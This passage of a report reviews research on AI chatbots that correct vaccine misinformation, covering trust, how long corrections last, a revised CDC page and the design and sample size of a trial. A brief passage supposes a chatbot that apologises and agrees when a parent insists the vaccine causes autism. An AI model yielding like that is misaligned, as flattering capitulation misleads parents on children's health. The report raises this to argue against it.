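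Nobody in the bias experiment discussed vaccines, so 28% is only a rough guide to what would happen if the mother read that a drug company had paid for a chatbot. Her suspicion would be about money instead of party politics, and it would bear more directly on the chatbot's answer, since a company that sells vaccines gains if she believes they are safe.

### Corrections that other people read

Some corrections reach people who never asked for them, for example when a bot replies to a false post on social media. *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,576 American parents. Most of them saw a mock Reddit thread in which a user claimed that HPV vaccines increase the risk of multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases. A reply corrected the claim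 in the same words whether it came from an account called "AI_checker" or from an ordinary user.

In some versions, another user then said that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. Either no one replied to this second claim, the bot repeated its first correction, the bot gave a new answer that addressed the claim, or a user answered it. A control group saw no thread. The table gives the average accuracy of parents' beliefs on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means they were sure the claim was false.

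| What parents saw | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.26 | 3.58 |
| First claim, corrected by the bot | 3.53 | – |
| First claim, corrected by a user | 3.34 | – |
| Both claims, the second unanswered | 3.46 | 3.60 |
| Both claims, the bot repeats itself | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Both claims, the bot answers the second | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| Both claims, a user answers the second | 3.50 | 3.61 |

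When there was only one false claim, parents who saw the bot's correction had more accurate beliefs than parents who saw nothing, by 0.27 points (d of about 0.23). The user's correction had no significant effect, but it also did not differ significantly from the bot's, so the experiment does not show that bots are better. Only 46% to 60% of parents could recall who had written the first correction, so many may not have noticed the label, which would have limited its effect.

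Once the second claim appeared, none of the groups differed significantly from the control group or from each other. On average, beliefs about the first claim were still 0.16 to 0.24 points more accurate than in the control group. This is most of the original 0.27, though too little to be statistically significant in groups of about 220 people. The averages therefore don't support the conclusion that a second false claim cancels the first correction.

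The second claim was also a poor test of correction. Parents who saw it unanswered scored 3.60, compared with 3.58 for parents who had never seen it, so on average it had not misled them and there was no new effect for a correction to reverse. These parents were also reading other people's argument, whereas the mother in the example chooses her own objections. A chatbot that answers her second one is responding to something she believes.

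### When the chatbot made the mistake

A chatbot sometimes has to correct its own error. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk to Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk about hobbies and favourite dishes. Drew then made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

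Belief in the false statement fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups, but the groups differed in their opinions of Drew.

| Who corrected Drew | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Several people took Drew's correction as a sign of honesty. When Dr. Kerry corrected the error instead, one participant decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" an intention to lie.

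Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their experiment can't show this, because participants rated Drew only at the end and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no mistake. Self-correction might have restored lost trust, prevented a loss, or raised trust above its starting level. Drew also gave the self-correction group a reasoned explanation that the other groups got from someone else, so it had an extra chance to impress them.

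The study was small as well. Its statistics imply that the main analysis covered 102 people, or 34 per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it is at least:

2.8 × √(2 / 34) ≈ 0.68 standard deviations

The three methods could therefore differ noticeably in how well they correct a belief. Even less data supports the finding that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their minds more when Drew corrected itself.

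It still makes sense for a chatbot to admit its errors in the same conversation, because the user is there to read the correction. But giving in to a user looks much like correcting a mistake. If the mother insists that the vaccine causes autism and the chatbot apologises and agrees, she may think the chatbot is more honest than before. A chatbot should therefore change its answer only when there is new evidence, and say what that evidence is.

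### Trusting a chatbot and choosing to use one

Trust during a conversation affects how much a correction changes each user's belief, while willingness to start one affects how many people the correction reaches. People often have one without the other. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (March 2026) reported that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, most of them because they wanted quick advice. But in a Gallup poll that PBS describes, only about a third of recent users said they trusted the accuracy of AI health information.

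People can also prefer a chatbot for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy. According to PBS, about two in ten users had felt ignored or dismissed by a health care provider, and a similar share were too embarrassed to talk to a person. The mother may find it easier to tell a chatbot about her friend's son than to tell a doctor who has already lost patience with her.

A bias warning can reduce both kinds of trust. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20). Suppose that a similar warning about a health chatbot weakened its corrections by 28% and also led a fifth of potential users to stay away. The chatbot would keep this share of its total effect:

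0.72 × 0.80 ≈ 58%

The one-fifth figure is invented, because the experiment measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back. Ballot and colleagues likewise recruited only people who had used chatbots before, so this evidence leaves out people who refuse on principle to discuss health with an AI.

KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider* (2026) links frequent chatbot use to belief in vaccine myths, based on a poll of 2,480 US adults in May. Among those who used AI chatbots for health information at least weekly, 35% said it was definitely or probably true that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, compared with 20% of those who never did. The difference remained after KFF accounted for age, race and ethnicity, education, partisanship and insurance status.

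This correlation doesn't show that chatbots taught anyone the myth. In KFF's poll, 66% of adults said they had heard the claim, and most will have had chances to hear it elsewhere. The correlation could also arise because people without a health care provider they trust were more likely to believe the claim (39%, compared with 24% of those with one) and may turn to chatbots more. KFF doesn't list having a trusted provider among its controls.

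It seems more likely that people who already suspect MMR causes autism turn to chatbots than that chatbots give them the idea, because the leading assistants usually say that it does not. Chatbots can still reinforce the belief by going along with questions that assume it. Either way, about a third of the people who regularly ask chatbots about their health believe the claim or lean towards it, so a chatbot that corrects it well has many people to correct.

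### When official sources change or lose trust

A chatbot's credibility depends partly on the sources it cites. For years, a chatbot could quote the CDC's statement that vaccines do not cause autism. In November 2025 the agency revised its web page on the subject to say that the statement "is not an evidence-based claim" because studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk and a note saying it remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee.

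The new wording sets a standard that no research could meet, even for a claim such as "vaccines don't cause left-handedness." Every study's estimate has a margin of error, so a study can show that any effect is too small to explain more than a tiny share of cases, but it can't prove that the effect is exactly zero.

The revision creates difficulties with two kinds of parent. Citing the CDC will not persuade parents who already distrust it, just as readers ignored the mine's employee. Parents who trust the CDC now have an official reason to believe the myth, and may pass it on. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) mentions research suggesting that people are more willing to share false claims when they are attributed to an authoritative source.

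A chatbot restricted to official pages would repeat the revised text. A safer chatbot would treat an agency's page as evidence of what the agency says, and base its answers on the studies themselves and on health bodies in several countries. Its operators should also keep dated copies of the pages it uses and have experts review any change before it reaches users. The HPV chatbot in the Chinese trial drew on a database that experts had checked, so a new sentence on a government website would not have immediately changed its answers.

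If the mother cites the revised page, the chatbot should not pretend that the CDC still agrees with it. She can open the page and see for herself, and would then have good reason to doubt the rest of the answer. A better reply would be:

> You're right that the CDC changed that page in November 2025. It now says that studies haven't ruled out a link. No study can rule out every tiny effect, but researchers can check whether vaccinated children develop autism more often. In Denmark, they followed more than 650,000 children and found that those who had the MMR vaccine were no more likely to develop autism than those who hadn't.

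The chatbot concedes what is true in her objection without asking her to choose between two authorities. It also leaves out the political appointees behind the revision. They are relevant to how much weight the page deserves, but mentioning them unprompted could make the chatbot look partisan, and perceived partisan bias weakened the corrections on economics. No experiment has compared a reply that explains the politics with one that leaves them out. If she asks who changed the page, the chatbot should tell her, because avoiding the question would make it seem to have something to hide.

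## How long corrected beliefs last

A correction's effect is usually strongest in the first few minutes, and much of it has often faded weeks later. The mother might finish her conversation fairly sure that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, but be as worried as before by her son's appointment a month later. In trials of AI, conspiracy beliefs stayed lower for two months after a conversation, but a chatbot's effect on parents' intention to vaccinate against HPV had mostly disappeared by day 45.

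### Why belief creeps back

Corrections fade partly because a claim can still feel familiar after people have forgotten that it is false. *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017) gives the example of the myth that playing Mozart to a child raises its IQ. Weeks after reading a correction, a parent may feel that Mozart and IQ are connected without remembering why. True statements don't have this problem, because familiarity and memory of the explanation both lead people to call them true.

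In one experiment, 93 Australian students rated their belief in 20 myths and 20 facts from 0 to 10 and read an explanation of each. They rated them again immediately, after 30 minutes or after a week. Belief in the facts lasted the whole week, while belief in the myths began to return. A second experiment with 109 people over 50 found the same pattern after a week, and by three weeks belief in the facts had fallen too. People aged 65 or over retained the corrections less well than those aged 50 to 64.

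Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, directly measured whether people remembered corrections. They corrected 16 false claims, such as that mercury in vaccines can cause harm, and followed 612 Americans for a month. The group who remembered being told a claim was false but believed it anyway did not grow over that month, while the rate of forgetting quadrupled. After a month, 57% of those who believed the misinformation thought the researchers had told them it was true. Differences in memory accounted for 66% of the variation in how far belief returned.

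This study also weakens the case that familiarity is to blame. Belief in myths returned more than belief in facts faded, but the gap was much smaller when the researchers compared myths and facts that people had rated similarly at the start. The link between memory and belief is also a correlation, and someone who has gone back to believing a claim may guess that the study called it true. *Combatting rumors around the French election* gives another reason for caution about that link. People who answered questions about a fact-check straight after reading it remembered the article better a week later, but they believed the rumours just as much as people who hadn't answered the questions.

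People also encounter the claim again after it has been corrected. According to *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, repetition makes the claim more familiar, and so more tempting to accept when someone can't recall the details of the correction. The mother may talk to the chatbot once but hear the claim from her friend every week.

A return towards the starting point is not a backfire effect. Swire-Thompson and colleagues measure the return as a share of the original fall. If belief drops from 60 to 40 and is back at 55 a month later, the share is:

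(55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75

The correction has lost 75% of its effect. A score above 1 would mean belief had risen past 60. In the 2017 experiments, average belief in the myths never rose above its starting level, even after three weeks. Among the students, belief in one myth out of 20 did after a brief correction, rising from 5.04 to 5.33, which could easily be chance. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested for a backfire effect under conditions that should encourage one, with unfamiliar claims, a week's delay and a distracting task. The first experiment found weak signs of one, but two larger or closely matched follow-ups found evidence against it.

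### Follow-ups of ordinary fact-checks

The most encouraging follow-up results come from Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood's simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They tested fact-checks of 22 statements, including, according to IDDP's *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?*, a false claim that saltwater kills COVID-19. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) reports that most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later and varied little between countries, though a detectable effect can be much smaller than it was at first.

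Fact-checks of COVID-19 myths did worse in a study by John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and others, described in Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* (2022). Participants in the United States and Great Britain read either four articles debunking false claims, such as that antibiotics treat the disease, or four unrelated articles. The fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by about 30% in the American sample and 45% in the British one. By the next survey, about a month later in the United States and two months later in Britain, the researchers could no longer detect a significant effect.

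Their samples were large enough to limit how much could have survived. The initial effects were 0.227 points in the United States and 0.248 in Britain. The researchers could rule out remaining effects larger than 0.055 and 0.087 points, so the fact-checks kept at most about this much:

- United States: 0.055 / 0.227 ≈ 24%
- Great Britain: 0.087 / 0.248 ≈ 35%

The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because an effect could be detectable at two weeks and almost gone at four or eight. The COVID-19 study also took place when people were hearing about the disease every day, and the researchers suspect that the volume of news and misinformation overwhelmed the effect of their articles. A parent of a one-year-old is in a somewhat similar position, because vaccines come up in conversations with friends, relatives and doctors.

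### How much of an AI correction's effect remains

To compare trials that used different scales, divide the later effect by the immediate one:

share kept = effect at follow-up / effect immediately afterwards

Each effect should be a difference from a control group questioned at the same time. In the Pennsylvania HPV trial, for example, the default chatbot raised intention by 12.1 points at first and by 3.7 points at day 45:

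3.7 / 12.1 ≈ 31%

The interval around the 3.7 points runs from about zero to 7.5, so even if the first figure were exact, the share of the effect that lasted could be anywhere from about zero to 62%.

The table applies the formula to the AI studies with follow-ups. The two newest are described below it.

| Topic and outcome | Length of contact | Delay | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, belief | 8.4 minutes on average | 2 months | About all |
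| HPV vaccine, intention (default chatbot) | At least 3 minutes | 45 days | 31% |
| HPV vaccine, intention (conversational chatbot) | At least 3 minutes | 45 days | 36% |
| Miscaptioned photographs, accuracy | Typically under a minute in Singapore | 1 week | None, but very uncertain |
| Women's health, belief (local presenter) | 12-minute video | 3 weeks | 115%, without a control group at follow-up |
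| Women's health, belief (Western presenter) | 12-minute video | 3 weeks | 113%, without a control group at follow-up |

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people in the United States, India and Singapore saw real photographs with false captions. One photograph of an Amish parade in Ohio in 2020 had a caption about Amish voters registering in Pennsylvania in 2024. Participants got links to sources, a written explanation, a conversation with a chatbot, or no correction. The chatbot asked them to compare the photograph with the caption and examine the evidence, and gave its verdict only at the end. A week later, participants judged more captions without help.

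At first, people who had used the chatbot were slightly more accurate than the control group, by 0.062 points on a scale from 1 to 5 (d = 0.10). The links and the written explanation had no detectable effect on accuracy, although all three corrections made people less willing to share the false claims. Over the following week, the chatbot group lost 0.100 points relative to the control group, which is more than it had gained:

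0.062 − 0.100 ≈ −0.04

This subtraction is rough because only about half of the participants could be matched to a follow-up survey. The interval for the change runs from a loss of about 0.22 points to a gain of 0.02. This includes zero, so the study can't quite rule out that the chatbot's full effect lasted.

Jaidka and colleagues conclude that the richer the interaction, the faster its effect fades, since the effect shrank most in the chatbot group and least in the links group. But the links and the explanation had almost no effect at first, so there was little to fade.

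Many of the photographs in the follow-up were new, so it also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to claims the chatbot had never discussed. This is much harder than remembering that one claim is false. Jaidka and colleagues cite the month-long study by Rani, Danry and colleagues, in which 67 people finished a programme of AI dialogues about news. They judged news more accurately while they had the AI, but four weeks after losing it they were less accurate than when they began. The mother doesn't need a general skill to decide about one vaccine, so these results are only indirect evidence about how long her new belief would last.

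The women's health study is closer to her situation, and its results look far better. In *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed an AI-generated video about ten myths to women in a low-income part of Delhi, many of whom could not read well. The myths included that vaccines cause infertility and that infertility is always the woman's fault. The presenter looked like either a local health worker or a Western woman, but spoke the same Hindi script.

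Belief scores ran from −1 for accepting the myths to +1 for rejecting them. With the local presenter, the average rose by 0.121 during the first session and was 0.139 above its starting level three weeks later. With the Western presenter, the gains were 0.064 and 0.072. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gains with the local presenter are about 6 and 7 points.

The videos' effect may have faded despite these figures. The researchers questioned the 84 women in the control group only in the first session, so nobody knows whether their answers would also have improved over three weeks. The women who watched a video answered the same five questions four times, and the repetition alone might have made them reconsider. Test-retest reliability was also very low, at 0.24. The local presenter's advantage over the Western one disappeared at two weeks and was largest at three, which is unlikely for a real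 effect.

Each session also included questions about the same myths in words the women had not heard before, which helps check whether they had merely learned the expected answers. Just after the video, women who had seen the local presenter did better on these new questions than the control group. But they had started with more accurate beliefs, scoring 0.203 on the original questions compared with 0.039 in the control group. When Rani and colleagues adjusted for each woman's starting score, neither video had a detectable benefit on the new questions. The gain on the repeated questions may therefore come partly from remembering what to say.

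### Why the conspiracy result lasted and the HPV result faded

The two trials measured different outcomes. Belief in a conspiracy theory is a judgment about a statement, while a parent's intention to vaccinate also depends on her partner, the cost and how soon she has to decide. Parents may also express more enthusiasm just after reading about cancer than they will feel in an ordinary week. The official web pages in the HPV trial kept only 44% of their effect, so fading isn't peculiar to chatbots. The difference in outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because the COVID-19 fact-checks changed beliefs and those changes were mostly or entirely gone within two months.

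How deeply people process a correction might help explain the rest. The conspiracy believers wrote out their own evidence and then spent over eight minutes on the AI's answers to it, which should leave more to remember than a quick exchange about a photograph. In the three-country study, the logged conversations averaged only three or four messages, and one American participant, asked about conflicting evidence, replied that many people had given out a lot of information. The best experimental support comes from research on ordinary corrections, in which Swire and colleagues found that detailed explanations had their greatest advantage over brief ones after a long delay. But the women in Delhi only watched a video, and their gains appeared to last. Nobody has randomly assigned people to short and long AI conversations about a health myth and compared their beliefs weeks later.

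What people hear between the conversation and the follow-up could matter at least as much. A participant's friends are unlikely to repeat the exact conspiracy claim the participant discussed with the AI, but a hesitant parent will keep hearing about vaccines. This would also explain why the effects of the COVID-19 fact-checks faded quickly. The evidence is circumstantial, because the trials didn't record what participants read or heard in between. Other people can also reinforce a correction. The women in Delhi mostly watched the video together, and many said they would pass it on.

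Loss of participants is the least convincing explanation. It can certainly be severe. In a British study of COVID-19 corrections, Challenger, Sumner and Bott (2022), in *COVID-19 myth-busting*, began with 2,215 people and had 1,291 left for a second test at least six days later. If people who go back to their old belief are more likely to leave, the effect among those who stay will look too durable. The conspiracy experiment can withstand this problem. Even if everyone who left had returned to their original belief, it would have kept most of its effect:

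12.7 / 16.8 ≈ 76%

In an early analysis of the HPV trial, only about half of the parents had usable answers at day 45. But dropout would explain the fading only if the parents the chatbot had persuaded were the ones who left. That could happen if they had made up their minds and lost interest in the surveys, but there is no particular sign of it.

The outcome measured and people's exposure to the claim outside the trial therefore seem the most likely reasons that some corrections lasted longer than others, though the trials differ in too many ways to separate the two. The claim that vaccines cause autism is a belief, like the conspiracy theories, but parents keep hearing it, as people kept hearing COVID-19 myths. Until researchers follow people with corrected vaccine beliefs for longer, a health service would be wise to assume that a single conversation loses more than half of its effect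 within six weeks.

### Reminders and repeat conversations

If corrections fade, the obvious remedy is to repeat them. Nyhan drew that conclusion from the COVID-19 study and told Dartmouth that, without repetition, people will tend to drift back towards what they believed before. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also recommend repetition, because forgetting explains much of why people return to their old beliefs.

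The COVID-19 study tested part of this idea by having some participants read the same fact-checks in two surveys. The second reading lowered belief in the false claims again, but the researchers found no sign that the earlier reading made the second more effective. In the American sample, they found no consistent effect of either reading seven months later. A booster therefore seems to restore a correction's effect without making it larger or more durable. A new argument or a different source might add more than repeating the same articles.

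If that is right, the timing of a reminder matters more than the number of reminders. Suppose a conversation lowers the mother's belief by 10 points, the effect halves every two weeks, and the appointment is six weeks away. The rate is invented, but it shows the problem:

10 × 0.5³ ≈ 1.3 points

A reminder in the second week would also have mostly worn off by then. One sent the day before the appointment would bring the effect back to roughly 10 points if it worked as well as the original conversation. It should repeat the explanation about the timing of the first dose, because she is more likely to have forgotten that than the conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism. Quizzing her on the earlier conversation looks less promising, since quizzes improved memory of the fact-check about the French election without reducing belief in the rumours.

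Vaccination also makes the chatbot's task easier than many other health decisions do, because the correction only has to last until the injection, and the chatbot can return to the subject before the next dose. Someone who believes a diet can replace cancer treatment may have to resist that belief through months of unpleasant therapy, so one well-timed message is unlikely to be enough.

None of the vaccine trials compared repeat conversations with a single one, so they don't show whether repeat conversations are better. Parents in the Chinese HPV trial typically logged in only once despite repeated reminders, so parents may ignore an invitation to another long chat even if they would read a two-sentence message.

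## How to design a study of a chatbot that debunks

The trial that health services most need would test whether a chatbot is better than an official leaflet at reducing parents' belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and whether more of their children then get the vaccine. Several health services could run it together, recruiting parents who believe the claim and have a child due for the first dose. They would randomly assign each parent to the chatbot or a comparison group, measure belief immediately afterwards and again six weeks later, and check vaccination records after six months.

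### What to compare the chatbot with

Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the Pennsylvania HPV trial's senior author, told Penn Engineering that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." It isn't a fair test of whether a chatbot should replace a leaflet, but it does test whether a chatbot is better than nothing. The model trial has four comparison groups.

| Comparison group | Question it answers | Error it prevents |
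|---|---|---|
| No message beyond usual care | Is the chatbot better than nothing? | Crediting the chatbot with changes that would have happened anyway |
| A chat with the same AI about another subject | Does it matter what the AI says about vaccines? | Crediting the arguments with the effect of chatting to an AI |
| An official leaflet, read for equal time | Is the chatbot better than what parents already get? | Paying for a chatbot that adds nothing |
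| The same facts as static text | Does the conversation add anything to the facts? | Crediting the conversation with the effect of better information |

The leaflet should address the autism claim directly, because a chatbot could easily outperform a general list of facts. It should also be about as easy to read as the chatbot's replies. The Pennsylvania trial, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), used official pages that ranged from a sixth-grade reading level in the United Kingdom to a ninth-grade level in the United States. A chatbot could outperform the harder page just by using shorter words.

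The static text is the hardest part to prepare because every conversation covers different facts. One solution is to pair participants. When a parent finishes a conversation, an LLM lists the facts from the conversation and turns them into a short text. The next parent in the static group who gave the same reason for her belief reads that text. Both parents then get the same facts, chosen for the same worry, but only one can reply. If every parent in the static group read one standard text instead, the chatbot could do better because of tailoring or because of conversation, and the trial couldn't show which.

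The no-message group raises an ethical problem, since it leaves parents with a false belief just when their child is due for a vaccine. These parents should still get the usual reminders and appointments, and they should get the leaflet once the trial ends. The group should be no larger than necessary.

### Regression to the mean

A debunking trial needs people who believe the claim. Researchers usually find them by asking many people to rate it and inviting those who give high ratings. Some of these people are firm believers, but others happened to answer higher than usual that day. When they all rate the claim again, the average will be lower even if nobody has corrected them, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

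Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives a formula for its size. The expected second average is the population's average plus the recruits' distance from it, multiplied by the correlation between the two ratings. Suppose the population averages 40 out of 100, test-retest reliability is 0.7, and the recruits average 75:

40 + 0.7 × (75 − 40) = 64.5

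Belief has fallen by 10.5 points without any treatment. With a standard deviation of 25, that is a d of 0.42, slightly larger than the average effect of a real correction. Without a control group, researchers would attribute the whole drop to the chatbot.

Random assignment solves this, because regression lowers the average equally in every group and so cancels out when researchers compare the groups' averages. Subtracting a calculated 10.5 points would be a poor substitute. Linden tested the formula on 118 people who had filled in a health questionnaire twice, three months apart, without treatment. The 34 with the worst physical health scores improved by 8.3 points, but the formula predicted only 3.4, because it assumes a bell curve and the scores were skewed. Belief in a myth is often skewed too, with many people near zero.

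It also helps to recruit parents on one rating, ask again a week later, before the trial begins, and use the second answer as the baseline. In the example, the baseline would average about 64.5, and an untreated group should stay near that level. Researchers must keep the parents whose second rating is lower, because removing them would again select for unusually high answers.

Regression to the mean can also mislead researchers about who benefits. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the change in a score is always correlated with the starting score, usually negatively. The strongest believers will therefore tend to show the largest falls, whatever the chatbot does. To claim that the chatbot works best on them, researchers have to show that its advantage over the leaflet is largest in that group. Regression can also make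 a correction look harmful. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) describes an experiment by Horne and colleagues in which the people most favourable to vaccines became less favourable, which Horne's team attributed to regression to the mean.

Answering questions about a belief might also change it. In *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014) note that people in the control groups of alcohol trials commonly cut down on drinking, perhaps partly because researchers asked them about it. All the groups in the model trial should therefore answer the same questions at the same times.

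### How many parents the trial needs

For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because d is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

The effect size (d) to plan for depends on the comparison group. If that group gets no message, the average correction effect of about 0.4 is a reasonable guess, and 100 parents per group would be enough. If it gets the leaflet, the difference will be much smaller, because the leaflet is also a correction. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, find the same pattern: teaching often beats no teaching by 0.7 to 1.0, but two active methods often differ by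 only 0.1 to 0.3. At d = 0.1, the trial needs 1,600 parents per group.

Adjusting for each parent's baseline belief reduces the required sample size, because it removes the variation in final ratings that comes from differences that existed before the trial, which is often much of the total. If r is the correlation between baseline and follow-up ratings, the sample shrinks to 1 − r² of its original size (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019, *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*).

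| Difference to detect | In points, if the standard deviation is 25 | Parents per group | Adjusted, r = 0.5 | Adjusted, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.4 | 10 | 100 | 75 | 51 |
| d = 0.2 | 5 | 400 | 300 | 204 |
| d = 0.1 | 2.5 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 816 |

Planning with a correlation of 0.5 between before and after ratings is safer. Walters and colleagues found that average across 20 trials of patients' own reports, with lower correlations over longer delays. Recruiting only believers also tends to lower the correlation, because their ratings are more alike. Analysing before-and-after changes is less efficient than adjusting for baseline ratings. It multiplies the required sample by 2 − 2r, which makes no difference at r = 0.5 and increases the sample when r is lower.

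Randomising whole school classes or clinics costs participants. Parents in one class hear the same rumours and share the same local clinic, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 unrelated parents. With m parents per class, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The ICC, or intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between classes. For classes of 20 and an ICC of 0.05, Naqvi and colleagues calculate that the required sample grows by a factor of 1.95. The trial reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* had 2,671 parents in 180 classes, or about 15 per class. With the same ICC, the factor would be about 1.7, raising the required sample from 1,200 parents per group to roughly 2,030. Randomising by class prevents parents from sharing the chatbot with a comparison group in the same class. The model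 trial gives each parent a personal link, so it can randomise individuals despite a little sharing, which would make the chatbot's advantage look slightly smaller than it is.

The groups don't all have to be the same size. The chatbot, leaflet and static-text groups each need 1,200 parents at follow-up because the differences between them may be tiny. The no-message and unrelated-chat groups can have 300 each, which still lets the trial detect this difference from the chatbot:

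2.8 × √(0.75 × (1/1,200 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.16

That makes 4,200 parents at six weeks. In the Pennsylvania trial, 893 of the 1,297 parents answered the intention question at day 45, a loss of 31%. If the model trial loses 30%, it has to start with:

4,200 / 0.70 = 6,000

If one in four parents qualified, the health services would have to screen 24,000 to recruit this many. They should first decide whether an advantage of 2.5 points would justify paying for a chatbot. If they would pay only for an advantage of 5 points, 300 parents per main group at follow-up would be enough. Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that matters and, because of publication bias, treating published effects as upper limits.

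Some health services may only want to know that the chatbot is no worse than the leaflet, perhaps because parents find it easier to use. A small trial that finds no significant difference doesn't establish this. The researchers have to decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable, then show that the whole confidence interval lies above that limit. If the limit is a d of 0.1 and the two are truly equally good, the trial needs the same 1,600 parents per group before adjustment.

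### What to measure

The main outcome is how strongly parents believe the autism claim six weeks after the conversation. Parents also rate their belief immediately after the conversation, which shows whether a weak result at six weeks is because the correction had little effect at first or because its effect faded.

Several questions should measure the belief, because a single answer contains a lot of noise. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four equally good ones has a reliability of:

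(4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8

That is above the usual recommended minimum of 0.7. The questions could ask whether MMR causes autism, whether delaying it lowers the risk, and whether some autistic children would not be autistic if they had not had the vaccine. A fourth should be worded in the opposite direction, such as "vaccinated and unvaccinated children are equally likely to be autistic", to catch people who agree with everything. The researchers should also check that the questions measure one belief. Horne's team combined five questions about vaccines into a reliable scale, but another group reanalysed the answers to each question separately because it thought the questions measured different things.

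Parents should also rate true claims. Suppose belief in false claims falls from 60 to 45 and belief in true ones falls from 80 to 65. The gap is still 20 points, so the parents have become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. One true claim should be that MMR sometimes causes a fever. A chatbot that persuades a mother that the vaccine has no side effects may lose her trust if her child gets a fever a week after the injection.

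Vaccination should come from official records. Parents may misremember or say what sounds responsible, and records also cover those who stop answering surveys. If 20% of the leaflet group's children get the vaccine within six months, the number needed per group to detect a rise to 24% is:

7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.04² ≈ 1,680

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Each main group starts with about 1,714 parents, so the trial is just large enough. It would probably miss a rise of two percentage points, which could still matter during a measles outbreak.

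The surveys should also ask how much parents trust the chatbot or leaflet, their doctor and the health service, in case the correction reduces that trust. Researchers can check what parents say about the chatbot against whether they return to it without a reminder.

The last outcome is harm from wrong answers. An AI can compare every factual claim in every conversation with a reference list that experts have agreed in advance. Two clinicians then check everything it flags, plus a random sample of 300 conversations it passed. If they find no serious error in that sample, the true rate among passed conversations is probably below:

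3 / 300 = 1%

The clinicians should look for bad advice as well as false statements, since a chatbot can deny that vaccines cause autism and then help a parent plan to delay vaccination. They have to do these checks during the trial so staff can quickly contact a parent who has received dangerous advice. The leaflet and the static texts need the same checks.

### Guessing what the researchers want

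Parents who have argued with a chatbot about vaccines can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some will give it. This is a *demand effect*. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer knew of only one correction study that had asked participants to guess its purpose, and nearly all guessed that it was about how people update their memories.

The researchers can make the trial's purpose harder to guess by placing the vaccine questions in a longer survey about children's sleep, food and health. They can collect the baseline a week before the conversation, as the Pennsylvania team did, and end the last survey by asking parents what they think the trial was testing. Comparing the chatbot with the leaflet also helps, because leaflet readers can guess the purpose too, so demand effects should raise both groups' results by similar amounts. Parents who got no message have few clues about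 the purpose, so demand effects will exaggerate the chatbot's advantage over them the most. Vaccination records are the best safeguard, because few parents would have a child vaccinated just to please a researcher.

### Unequal dropout

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can become different if more people drop out of one than another. This happened in the Pennsylvania trial, where about 81% of parents in each chatbot group answered the main question straight after the task, compared with 87% of those given official pages and 90% of those given no message. Most of the difference came from parents who opened the survey but didn't finish it. There were 39 and 33 of them in the two chatbot groups, compared with 9 and 11 in the other two groups.

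Suppose a chatbot changes nobody's mind and the average belief is 65. The conversation annoys some firm believers, and a tenth of the group leaves, with an average belief of 90. The average of those who remain is:

(65 − 0.1 × 90) / 0.9 ≈ 62.2

The chatbot seems to have lowered belief by 2.8 points, more than the 2.5 points that the model trial is looking for.

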